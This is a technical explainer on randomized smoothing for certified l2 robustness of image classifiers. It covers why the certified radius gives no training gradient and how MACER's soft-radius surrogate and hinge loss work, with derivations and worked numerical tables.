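# Differentiable surrogates for the certified radius in training, and their effect on clean accuracy

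## Randomized smoothing and how its guarantees are measured

Randomized smoothing turns an image classifier into one whose predictions provably stay the same when someone alters the image slightly. Each prediction comes with a certified radius, a distance within which no alteration can change the label. Because a larger radius is a stronger guarantee, several training methods try to increase it directly. They can't use the gradient of the radius as certification measures it, because certification counts discrete votes, so they optimize a differentiable stand-in, or surrogate. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) builds one from a softened version of the vote. Networks trained this way certify larger radii on average, but they often label fewer unaltered images correctly.

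An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker makes to an image so that a classifier fails, and it is typically too small for a person to notice. The l2 distance measures its size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of l2 size 1.0 can change one pixel value from black to white, or shift a thousand of them by about 3% each. Most defences are empirical, meaning that they stop the attacks their designers tried, and many later failed against stronger attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size. In 2019, randomized smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on ImageNet, a benchmark of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

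### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The method needs a base classifier f, which is the trained network, and a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise that goes onto each pixel value. Imagine making endless noisy copies of an image x and passing each one through f. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that comes up most often:

g(x) = the label c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

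Write p_A for the top-class probability, the probability that f gives this most common label to a noisy copy, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g keeps its answer under every perturbation of l2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It takes a probability and returns the point with that much of the area under the bell curve to its left. Its value is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9, and about 2.33 for 0.99, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

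The proof is easiest to see with two classes. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The guarantee has to hold for every base classifier with the same p_A, including the one whose probability of the top label falls the most after this move. An argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about optimal statistical tests, shows that this worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of the top label falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof assumes nothing about the network's architecture, which is why the method scales to large networks.

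Two earlier papers proved guarantees of this kind with smaller radii. The 2019 radius is tight, meaning that one cannot prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. A particular network may well be robust beyond it. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier beyond its certified radii and found a perturbation that changed the label for 17% of images within 1.5R and for 53% within 2R. Zhai and colleagues therefore distinguish the robust radius, which is the true distance to the nearest change of label, from the certified radius, which is a lower bound on it.

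In practice nearly everyone uses a simpler formula. The runner-up can have at most the probability that the top label leaves over, so p_B ≤ 1 − p_A, and putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the one-probability formula gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. If the runner-up has only 0.05 of the votes, the two-probability formula gives about 0.37. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the one-probability formula never gives the larger radius, and that it gives no certificate once p_A is 0.5 or less, where the two-probability formula can still give a positive radius. Cohen and colleagues used the one-probability formula anyway because the votes that miss the top label tend to go to a single runner-up, in which case the two formulas nearly agree.

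### Certification by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so certification estimates it. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Fresh copies keep the choice of label from biasing the count.
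3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is usually 0.001. The bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the candidate label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes in the example above go to the candidate, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius about 0.316, so sampling barely reduces the radius. It reduces the radius far more when all 100,000 votes agree. If the true probability were p, a unanimous vote would have probability p^100,000. The lower bound is the p at which this equals α, which is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.8, so no image can get a radius above roughly 3.8σ. This applies even to a classifier that returns the same label for every input,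 whose true radius is infinite. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same cap for these settings.

The cap on the certified radius is about 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. This is why certified accuracy in published tables falls to zero past a certain radius, whatever the training method. More sampling raises the cap only slightly, and a million samples would take it from about 3.8σ to about 4.3σ.

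Sampling is also slow. On 2019 hardware, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of them. A percentage measured on 500 images has a standard error of about two points, so a one-point difference between two such ImageNet results could be due to chance.

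### Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and the average radius

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The measured value is approximate because each certificate can be wrong with probability up to α, but when Cohen and colleagues corrected for this, the corrected and uncorrected accuracy curves were almost the same.

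Clean accuracy is certified accuracy at radius 0. It measures the smoothed classifier on unperturbed images, not the base network without noise. An abstention counts as an error, so an image adds to clean accuracy only if its correct label demonstrably wins more than half of the noisy votes. Cohen and colleagues also describe a procedure that needs less computation, which returns a label without a radius and tests only whether the leading label beats the runner-up. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, this procedure labeled 69% of images correctly using 10,000 noise samples, while full certification gave a clean accuracy of 67%.

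Plotting certified accuracy against r gives a falling curve, and the curves of two classifiers often cross. Zhai and colleagues wanted a single number for such cases and used the average certified radius (ACR): the mean certified radius over the test set, with a zero for every misclassified image. It equals the area under the curve. To see why, write the radius of image i as

R_i = ∫₀^∞ 1[R_i ≥ r] dr

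which holds because the indicator is 1 until r reaches R_i and 0 afterwards. Averaging over images and swapping the sum with the integral turns the left side into the ACR and the right side into the integral of certified accuracy over r. Four images with radii 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 make a quick check. Their mean is 0.35. The curve stands at 75% up to 0.2, at 50% up to 0.4 and at 25% up to 0.8, and the three areas are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10.

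The identity also shows that ACR can rise while clean accuracy falls. Clean accuracy is the height of the curve at radius zero, and a classifier can lose height there but gain back more area at larger radii than it lost. Sun and colleagues have since argued for dropping ACR altogether.

### Gaussian training and the choice of σ

The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but it is useful only if the base classifier labels noisy images well. Because images have so many dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always moves a copy far from the original. At moderate σ, the noisy copies lie in a region with almost no clean training images, so there is little reason to expect a network trained only on clean images to classify them correctly.

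Gaussian training deals with this in the plainest way. At each step it adds fresh noise at level σ to the training images and minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y. With k noise draws per image the objective is

minimize the average over (x, y) of (1/k) Σᵢ L(x + εᵢ; y), where εᵢ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Cohen and colleagues justify training with Gaussian noise as an approximate way to maximize the probability of a correct vote. Their objective is the sum over training images of log P(f(x + ε) = y). They replace the yes-or-no vote with the network's softmax probability for y (softmax converts raw outputs into probabilities that sum to 1), then use Jensen's inequality to move the logarithm inside the average over the noise. The result is the negative of the cross-entropy on noisy images, so lowering this loss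 raises a lower bound on an approximation of the objective. In that sense Gaussian training already uses a surrogate, though its target is the correct vote and it has no separate term for the radius.

The training noise should match the certification noise. With certification fixed at σ = 0.5, networks trained at other noise levels had lower certified accuracy, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. Training with noise is universal, but its theoretical support is limited. In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) showed that it can't be expected to help without stronger assumptions about the data, and characterized distributions for which it does.

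The noise level itself trades accuracy for radius. For a given p_A, doubling σ doubles R. But more noise also buries more of the image, and p_A falls. The CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues, for Gaussian training with a 110-layer residual network, show both effects (certified accuracy in %):

| σ | r = 0 (clean) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
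| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

Raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 19 points and improves certified accuracy only at radii above 1.0. On ImageNet, clean accuracy is 67%, 57% and 44% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

The ACR does not keep rising with σ either. Zhai and colleagues measured 0.416, 0.491 and 0.458 for Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 networks at those three noise levels. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found a similar peak at σ between 0.5 and 1.0. It attributes the decline to geometry, because the set of inputs that the smoothed classifier assigns to a bounded or narrow class shrinks as σ grows and eventually vanishes.

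In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) also show that, beyond a critical noise level, some labellings of the training data become impossible to fit. They model noise training as a weighted vote among training points, with nearer points weighing more. In their example, nine points lie in a plane, one labelled −1 and eight labelled +1, and the noise is uniform on a disc. The model can fit all nine labels when the disc has radius 1/8, but at radius 1/2 the neighbours outweigh the −1 point and the model labels it +1. A deep network is not a weighted vote among training points, so this is a plausible mechanism for the loss of accuracy rather than a measurement of it.

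### Two separate costs in accuracy

Clean accuracy can fall for two different reasons. One is smoothing a network that was never trained on noise. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and got a clean accuracy of about 10%, no better than guessing, against 77% for the same architecture trained with Gaussian noise. A smoothed ordinary ImageNet network had a clean accuracy of 12% and a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5, against 70% and 52% with Gaussian training. When they put a trained denoiser in front of the unchanged CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy rose to 72%, so the network could still classify most images once the noise was removed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also reports that certified accuracy drops sharply without noise in training. Gaussian training is the standard remedy,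 and any method that trains for a larger certified radius builds on it.

Adding a radius objective to the plain loss on noisy images, or replacing that loss with one, can also lower clean accuracy. Measuring this drop requires a strong baseline trained with Gaussian noise at the same σ. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on CIFAR-10 with four noise draws per image, the usual number for the newer methods, and it reached 81.3% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, up from 77% in 2019. Five published methods, including MACER, scored between 73.4% and 78.7% at that noise level. At σ = 1.0, the baseline reached 51.5% and the five methods between 39.5% and 45.7%. The gap was smaller on ImageNet, where CAT-RS matched the baseline's 43.6% at σ = 1.0.

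All five methods had a higher ACR than the baseline at every noise level on CIFAR-10. The trade-off between clean accuracy and certified accuracy at large radii was starkest for MACER at σ = 1.0, where clean accuracy fell from 51.5% to 39.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 6.0% to 18.6%.

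## Why the certified radius gives no usable training gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each weight, and the optimizer moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training for a larger certified radius in this way needs the derivative of the radius with respect to the weights, θ. By the chain rule, this is

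∂R/∂θ = σ · (Φ⁻¹)′(p_A) · ∂p_A/∂θ

Estimating p_A by counting votes during training gives a zero gradient ∂p_A/∂θ. The slope (Φ⁻¹)′(p_A), by contrast, grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

### A smooth probability and a count that does not move

The exact probability is not the obstacle. Cohen and colleagues worked it out for a two-class linear classifier, which returns the sign of w·x + b. Each vote is a step function of the weights, since the sign is either plus or minus. Yet the probability of the top label is

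p_A = Φ(|w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖))

which changes smoothly with w and b wherever w·x + b is not zero. Averaging over the noise makes it smooth. A small shift of the decision boundary moves a thin slice of the Gaussian cloud from one side to the other, and the probability in that slice is proportional to the shift. A textbook, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), gives the one-dimensional version: a step function averaged over Gaussian noise becomes the Gaussian distribution function, whose derivative is the bell curve. Zhai and colleagues note that for a neural network, too, the exact expectation is differentiable.

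Training cannot use the exact expectation, so it estimates the probability of the correct label from the fraction of correct votes among k noisy copies of each image. With 16 copies, the number Zhai and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, and 14 correct votes, the estimated probability is 0.875, and the estimated radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.29. A tiny change to one weight slightly shifts the network's outputs on all 16 copies, but it flips a vote only if two labels were almost tied on that copy. Usually none were, so the count stays at 14, the radius stays at 0.29, and the derivative is exactly zero. A larger change may flip a vote, and the radius then jumps to 0.38 (15 correct votes) or 0.22 (13). The estimated radius is therefore a step function of the weight.

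With a linear classifier, the exact p_A changes smoothly as the decision boundary moves, but an estimate made by counting noisy copies changes only in jumps. If an image has an exact p_A of 0.875 at σ = 0.25, moving the boundary 0.001 further away from it raises p_A by about 0.0008. With 16 noise draws, there is about a 1.3% chance that a noisy copy lies in the slice that changes sides, and if one does, the estimate rises by 1/16, or 0.0625. The expected rise is also about 0.0008, so the estimate is right on average. A smaller shift makes a jump less likely but doesn't change its size. Backpropagation holds the noise draws fixed and takes the shift to zero, so it misses every jump and returns a gradient of zero. More draws don't help, because each one contributes a zero gradient.

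Machine learning constantly relies on the rule that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, but that rule fails here. According to the textbook, it still holds for a function with a kink, such as the common ReLU, but for a step function the average of the gradients is 0 and the gradient of the average is not. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes the same failure for physical systems that make and break contact, where the dynamics can jump. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) notes that a gradient estimate with this kind of bias can be zero at points that are not optima of the original problem. A vote count is an extreme case because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, whether the network is good or bad.

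Putting a smoother loss on top of the votes doesn't help either. Jeong and Shin (2020) point out in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* that the sampled smoothed classifier is non-differentiable in practice, so even a smooth loss applied to its output has no gradient to pass back. Sun and colleagues give the same reason why nobody trains on the ACR directly. Cohen and colleagues had suggested training for certified accuracy at a chosen radius, which is even harder because it adds a second step function. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, for example, an image counts only if p_A is at least Φ(1), about 0.84, and the function is flat on both sides of that threshold even when p_A is exact.

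Replacing each step with a ramp provides a gradient, but if the ramp is very steep, a handful of draws will rarely land on it. In *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give an example in which a derivative equals 2N with probability 1/(2N) and is zero otherwise, so its mean is 1. With N = 16 draws, each draw has a 1 in 32 chance of landing on the ramp, where the slope is 32. About 60% of the time, no draw lands there and the estimate is zero; otherwise, the estimate is at least 2, twice the true value. They conclude that the number of draws has to grow at least in proportion to the steepest possible slope. Their example concerns the gradient with respect to the image, but the same arithmetic applies to the gradient with respect to a weight.

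### Stein's lemma: a gradient from votes alone

There is a way to get a gradient out of hard votes without differentiating them. Write p(x) for the probability that a noisy copy of image x receives label y, as an integral over all possible noisy copies z:

p(x) = ∫ 1[f(z) = y] · N(z; x, σ²I) dz

The image x appears only in the Gaussian density, which is smooth. Differentiating with respect to x therefore leaves the vote untouched and gives a formula that goes by the name of Stein's lemma:

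∇ₓ p(x) = E[ε · 1[f(x + ε) = y]] / σ²

One can estimate the gradient by drawing noise vectors, adding up those for which the noisy copy of the image got the correct label y, and dividing the sum by the total number of draws and by σ². If noisy copies get label y more often in one direction from the image, the sum tends to point in that direction.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, tried this estimator while developing SmoothAdv, a method that trains smoothed classifiers on adversarial examples. It appealed to them because it is unbiased, works for hard votes, and saves time and memory by avoiding backpropagation. They used it to attack smoothed classifiers, which requires a gradient with respect to the image, as the lemma provides. The attacks were "quite weak", and they speculated that the variance of the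 estimate was too high. They instead computed gradients through the network's softmax probabilities, which gave biased estimates but produced the strongest attacks in the paper.

A rough calculation supports the variance explanation. When p is 0.875, the length of the true gradient is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, or about 0.21/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. A linear classifier reaches this bound. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and each noise vector randomly perturbs all of them. With 16 draws, the random error in the estimate has a length of about 13/σ, some 60 times that of the gradient. Reducing the error to the gradient's length would take over 60,000 draws per image.

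*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* describes a standard way to reduce the variance, which is to subtract the vote on the unperturbed image from every noisy vote. This doesn't change the mean of the estimate, because the noise averages to zero. If the network labels the unperturbed image correctly, the number of draws needed falls to about 9,000, which is still far too many for a training step. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) finds that the number of samples needed for a useful estimate of this gradient rises linearly with the input dimension, which is about 150,000 for a full-size ImageNet image. Levine and colleagues report the same scaling for their estimate of the gradient's length.

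Even a precise estimate could not train the network directly, because the lemma gives the gradient with respect to the image rather than the weights. The weights enter the integral through f and not through the Gaussian density, so differentiating with respect to them still requires differentiating the step function. One could also add Gaussian noise to the weights and apply the lemma to those, which is the idea behind optimization methods called evolution strategies. The relevant dimension is then the number of weights, which is in the millions for the networks used here. According to the textbook, for one well-behaved class of functions, the best method that uses only function values is roughly P times slower than the best gradient method, where P is the number of parameters.

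### Where the radius is flat, infinite or too steep

Even if ∂p_A/∂θ were available, the radius would be a poor training objective. One reason is that it gives no gradient on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. Suppose an image's correct label has a probability of 0.3 and a wrong label has 0.7. The radius counts as zero and would stay there if the correct label rose to 0.4, so the gradient is zero too. An untrained network with ten classes mislabels about nine images in ten, so a pure radius objective would start with almost no gradient. The problem persists later in training. Sun and colleagues report that between 20% and 50% of CIFAR-10 images have a correct-label probability below 0.5 once training has converged, and that gradient descent on the average certified radius would not raise it.

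Training could instead use σΦ⁻¹(p) for every image, where p is the probability of the correct label, rather than counting misclassified images as zero. This value is negative when p is below 0.5, and its slope is nonzero everywhere. But Φ⁻¹ is as steep near 0 as it is near 1, so the images least likely to be classified correctly would get some of the largest gradients.

The estimate from a few draws can also be infinite. If all 16 votes are correct, the estimated probability is 1 and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, while 15 correct votes give a radius of only 1.53σ. Certification avoids this by using a lower confidence bound, but the bound is of little use with so few draws. At α = 0.001, 16 correct votes give a lower bound of only 0.65 on the probability and a radius of 0.38σ, and the 14 correct votes in the earlier example would cause the classifier to abstain. The bound depends on the same vote count,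 so its gradient is also zero.

The slope of Φ⁻¹ causes trouble well before the votes become unanimous. Since Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) = p, differentiating both sides gives

(Φ⁻¹)′(p) = 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

As p approaches 1, Φ⁻¹(p) moves out into the tail of the bell curve, where φ is tiny and its reciprocal is huge:

| p | Radius, in units of σ | Slope of Φ⁻¹ | Chance that 16 draws are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | under 0.01% |
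| 0.9 | 1.28 | 5.7 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 37.5 | 85% |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 297 | 98% |

The slope of the certified radius with respect to p_A is σ times the slope of Φ⁻¹. Sun and colleagues note that it exceeds 1000σ as p_A approaches 1. At p_A = 0.5 it is 2.5σ, which they describe as close to zero, though it is small only relative to the slope near 1. The slope at 0.999 is almost 120 times the slope at 0.5, so a few images that the network already classifies almost perfectly can dominate a training step.

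When p_A and its derivative are known exactly, the steepness of Φ⁻¹ can cancel out. For the linear classifier, σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is just |w·x + b|/‖w‖, the distance from the image to the boundary, and its gradient doesn't explode as that distance grows. The derivative of p_A shrinks in the tail at the same rate as the slope of Φ⁻¹ rises. But a training step has only an estimate of that derivative, and the slope multiplies any error in it. The same error is multiplied by about 50 times as much at p_A = 0.999 as at 0.9. In single precision, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 also rounds to exactly 1, which makes the radius infinite. Zhai and colleagues report that directly maximizing even a softened version of the radius leads to exploding gradients, which they trace to Φ⁻¹.

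### What a surrogate has to supply

A usable surrogate must change when the network's outputs change, even if no vote flips, and gradually enough that a few samples can estimate its gradient. That gradient must stay bounded as the probability approaches 1. Misclassified images also need a training signal, either from the surrogate or from a separate classification term. MACER formalizes similar requirements as three conditions on the loss.

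The cross-entropy loss of Gaussian training already provides a usable gradient. It is computed from softmax probabilities instead of votes, and its gradient with respect to each of the network's outputs never exceeds 1 in size and is largest for images the network gets badly wrong. But the loss does little to enlarge a radius that is already big. When the probability of the correct label rises from 0.99 to 0.999 on every noisy copy, the cross-entropy falls by only 0.009. When the top-class probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the certified radius grows by 0.76σ, which is more than it grows when that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

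## How MACER builds and optimizes a soft radius

MACER (maximizing the certified radius) trains with a cross-entropy loss plus a term that still rewards a larger radius after cross-entropy has almost stopped doing so. Zhai and colleagues call the method attack-free because training never searches for adversarial examples. They start from the certified error, replace each part with a differentiable surrogate, and then limit the size of the gradient.

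### Splitting the certified error

Fix a target radius r. An image counts as a certified error if the smoothed classifier g mislabels it, or if g labels it correctly but with a certified radius R below r. Both can't be true of the same image, so the error is a sum:

1[R < r] = 1[g(x) ≠ y] + 1[g(x) = y and R < r]

Zhai and colleagues call the two terms on the right the classification error and the robustness error. This split comes from earlier work, including TRADES, a 2019 adversarial training method.

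Each term is a step function, so each needs a surrogate, and the paper sets three conditions for one. The surrogate must never be smaller than the error it replaces, so that a low loss guarantees a low error. It must be differentiable with respect to the weights, except at occasional kinks like the one in ReLU. Its value and gradient must also be numerically stable to compute.

Cross-entropy stands in for the classification error. For the robustness error the paper uses a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line up to a threshold and is zero beyond it:

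λ · max(r + s − R, 0) · 1[g(x) = y], with s > 0 and λ ≥ 1/s

The constant s is slack added to the target radius r. If g is correct but R is below r, then r + s − R is more than s, and multiplying it by λ gives more than 1. In every other case the robustness error is 0 and the hinge loss is at least 0, so the bound holds.

The bound needs a small correction for cross-entropy. A misclassified image can have a correct-label probability just under 0.5, where the cross-entropy in natural logarithms is about 0.69, less than the 1 the bound requires. Base-2 logarithms would restore the bound. They only multiply the term by a constant, so the rest of the derivation is unaffected.

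### Replacing votes with probabilities

The hinge loss still contains R, which depends on a vote count and so has no usable gradient. Soft smoothing removes the votes. Write u_c(x) for the network's output for label c. The softmax probability with inverse temperature β is

z_c(x) = exp(β·u_c(x)) / Σ_c′ exp(β·u_c′(x))

Soft smoothing averages these probabilities over the noise, and the soft smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest average. In the earlier example, where 14 of the 16 noisy copies were classified correctly, a tiny change to one weight left the count at 14. The same change slightly shifts all 16 softmax probabilities, so their average changes and backpropagation gets a nonzero gradient.

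The inverse temperature β controls how closely a probability resembles a vote. Suppose the network's outputs for two labels on one noisy copy are 2.0 and 1.8. With β = 1, the leading label gets a probability of 0.55, whereas hard smoothing would give it the whole vote. With β = 16, it gets 0.96. As β goes to infinity, the leading label's probability approaches 1, the others approach 0, and soft smoothing becomes hard smoothing.

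Salman and colleagues had already used this approximation, with β = 1, to find adversarial examples for smoothed classifiers. They expected a larger β to bring the solution closer to the true one but make the optimization increasingly ill-behaved. Zhai and colleagues report that training stays stable if they use the large β only in the radius term, not in the cross-entropy.

Putting the averages into the two-probability formula gives the soft radius. Write z̄_c for the average probability of label c over the noise, y for the correct label, and b for the strongest other label. Then

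R_soft = (σ/2) · ξ, where ξ = Φ⁻¹(z̄_y) − Φ⁻¹(z̄_b)

If the soft smoothed classifier gets the image wrong, the soft radius is zero.

If an image's correct label averages 0.40 and the runner-up averages 0.35, the gap ξ is 0.13, so the soft radius is small but positive. The usual certification procedure would abstain with those vote shares.

### Why the soft radius is itself a certificate

R_soft uses average softmax probabilities where the 2019 theorem uses the probabilities of votes. Zhai and colleagues prove that the soft smoothed classifier keeps its label under every perturbation of l2 size below R_soft. The soft radius is therefore an exact guarantee about a slightly different classifier and an approximation to the certified radius of the usual one.

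The proof uses a lemma from Salman and colleagues that applies to any function h with values between 0 and 1. If ĥ(x) = E[h(x + ε)] is the average of h over Gaussian noise, then Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most d/σ when the image moves by a distance d. The function h could be a vote, which is always 0 or 1, or a softmax probability.

The argument is short when σ = 1. Let p = ĥ(x), and let u be any direction of length 1. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) in that direction is the slope of ĥ divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so it is enough to show that the slope of ĥ is never more than φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Stein's lemma gives that slope as

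E[h(x + ε) · (ε·u)]

Here ε·u is how far the noise reaches in direction u, and it follows a standard normal distribution. The function h gives each noise vector a weight of at most 1, and the weights must average p. The expectation is largest when h gives full weight to the vectors that reach furthest in direction u and none to the rest, because moving weight from a vector that reaches less far to one that reaches further raises the expectation. The vectors with full weight are those where ε·u is at least −Φ⁻¹(p), and the expectation is then exactly φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). For a general σ the distances scale, which produces the factor 1/σ.

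The worst-case function in this proof has a flat boundary, with votes of 0 on one side and 1 on the other. This is also the worst case in the 2019 proof, so allowing soft votes doesn't make the worst case any worse.

By the lemma, moving the image by δ lowers Φ⁻¹(z̄_y) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises the corresponding value for any other label by at most ‖δ‖/σ. A gap of ξ between the two values therefore can't close until 2‖δ‖/σ reaches ξ, which gives a radius of σξ/2.

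If the averages are 0.9 and 0.1 at σ = 0.25, their values on the Φ⁻¹ scale are 1.28 and −1.28. A perturbation of size 0.1 can move each value by at most 0.4, to 0.88 and −0.88, so the higher average is still at least 0.81 and the lower at most 0.19. The two can't become equal until the perturbation reaches 0.32.

Salman and colleagues also prove that the slope of ĥ itself is never more than √(2/π)/σ. A radius based on this simpler bound would need only the difference between the two averages, without Φ⁻¹, and its gradient could never explode. But the radius could never exceed about 0.63σ, even for an image with averages of 1 and 0, whereas certification with Φ⁻¹ can reach 3.8σ.

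### What the hinge does to the gradient

Since R_soft is σξ/2, the hinge loss can be written in terms of the gap:

λ · max(r + s − R_soft, 0) = (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0), with γ = 2(r + s)/σ

The target radius r and the slack s appear in the hinge term only as a sum, so Zhai and colleagues set γ directly instead of choosing a target radius. With σ = 0.25, γ = 8 and λ = 12, for example, r + s is 1.0. Since s has to be at least 1/12, this single setting of the hinge term bounds the robustness error of the soft smoothed classifier at every radius up to about 0.92.

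Once ξ passes γ, the term is zero and so is its gradient. Zhai and colleagues prove that this keeps the derivatives with respect to the two averages bounded. But their proof uses only that Φ⁻¹(z̄_y) is at most γ, so at γ = 8 the bound allows a slope of about 2 × 10¹⁴.

We can get a much better figure because the runner-up's probability is at most 1 − z̄_y. This means ξ is at least 2Φ⁻¹(z̄_y) whenever the correct label has a majority. Below the hinge, Φ⁻¹(z̄_y) is therefore less than 4, and the slope of Φ⁻¹ where its value is 4 is about 7,500.

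That is still steep, but the softmax layer offsets it, because changing the network's output barely moves a probability that is almost 1. Raising the correct label's output equally on every copy changes Φ⁻¹(z̄_y) at a rate of at most β(1 − z̄_y)/φ(Φ⁻¹(z̄_y)), which is only about 3.8 at the hinge with β = 16. In exact arithmetic this cancellation holds at any probability, but on a computer it fails once the average rounds to 1, which happens at about Φ⁻¹(z̄_y) = 5.4 in single precision. The hinge at 4 switches the gradient off before then.

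Setting γ = 8 hardly limits the radius. It corresponds to a soft radius of 4σ, or 1.0 at σ = 0.25, which is above the certification cap of about 3.8σ. An image can therefore reach the cap and still have a gradient that increases its soft radius. In practice, the radius term acts on nearly every correctly classified image throughout training.

### The full loss and the algorithm

With k noise draws, z̄_c(x) becomes the average of z_c(x + εⱼ) over the k copies, and the loss for one image is

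−log z̄_y(x) + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0) · 1[the soft smoothed classifier returns y]

MACER applies cross-entropy to every image, but it applies the radius term only to images that the soft smoothed classifier already labels correctly. A misclassified image has no radius to enlarge, so only cross-entropy trains the model to classify it correctly.

MACER computes cross-entropy by averaging the predicted probabilities over the noisy copies and then taking the logarithm, whereas Gaussian training takes the logarithm for each copy and then averages. If two copies give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 1.20 under Gaussian training and 0.69, the negative logarithm of 0.5, under MACER. One badly misjudged copy therefore raises the loss less under MACER. With a single noise draw and λ = 0, the two methods are identical.

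The algorithm takes the training set, σ, k, λ, γ, β and the initial weights, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a minibatch of n images with their labels.
2. Make k noisy copies of each image by adding Gaussian noise at level σ.
3. Run the network on all n × k copies and average the softmax probabilities over the k copies of each image.
4. Collect the images whose correct label has the highest average. Call this set G.
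5. For each image in G, find the label with the second-highest average.
6. For each image in G, compute the gap ξ between the correct label and that runner-up.
7. Take one step of any gradient-based optimizer on the weights to reduce

−(1/n) Σ log z̄_y + (λσ/2n) Σ max(γ − ξ, 0)

where the left-hand sum runs over all n images and the right-hand sum only over G.

Both sums are divided by n, whatever the size of G. With ten classes, the radius term acts on only about a tenth of the minibatch at the start of training, and on more of it as the network learns to classify.

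Adversarial training runs the network forwards and backwards several times to construct each attack before it updates the weights, whereas MACER updates the weights without this inner loop.

### Loss values for easy and misclassified images

This example uses σ = 0.25, λ = 12 and γ = 8, and an image whose averaged probabilities are 0.9 for the correct label and 0.1 for the runner-up. It assumes that both terms of the loss use the same averages, which simplifies the arithmetic.

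- The gap ξ is 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56, and the soft radius is 0.32.
- The factor λσ/2 is 1.5, so the radius term is 1.5 × (8 − 2.56), or about 8.2.
- The cross-entropy is −log 0.9, or about 0.1.

If instead the correct label has 0.3 and a wrong label 0.7, the radius term vanishes. Only the cross-entropy of −log 0.3 remains, which is about 1.2. The table gives the same calculation for other images with two competing labels:

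| Correct label | Other label | Soft radius | Cross-entropy | Radius term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.006 | 0.67 | 11.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 8.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
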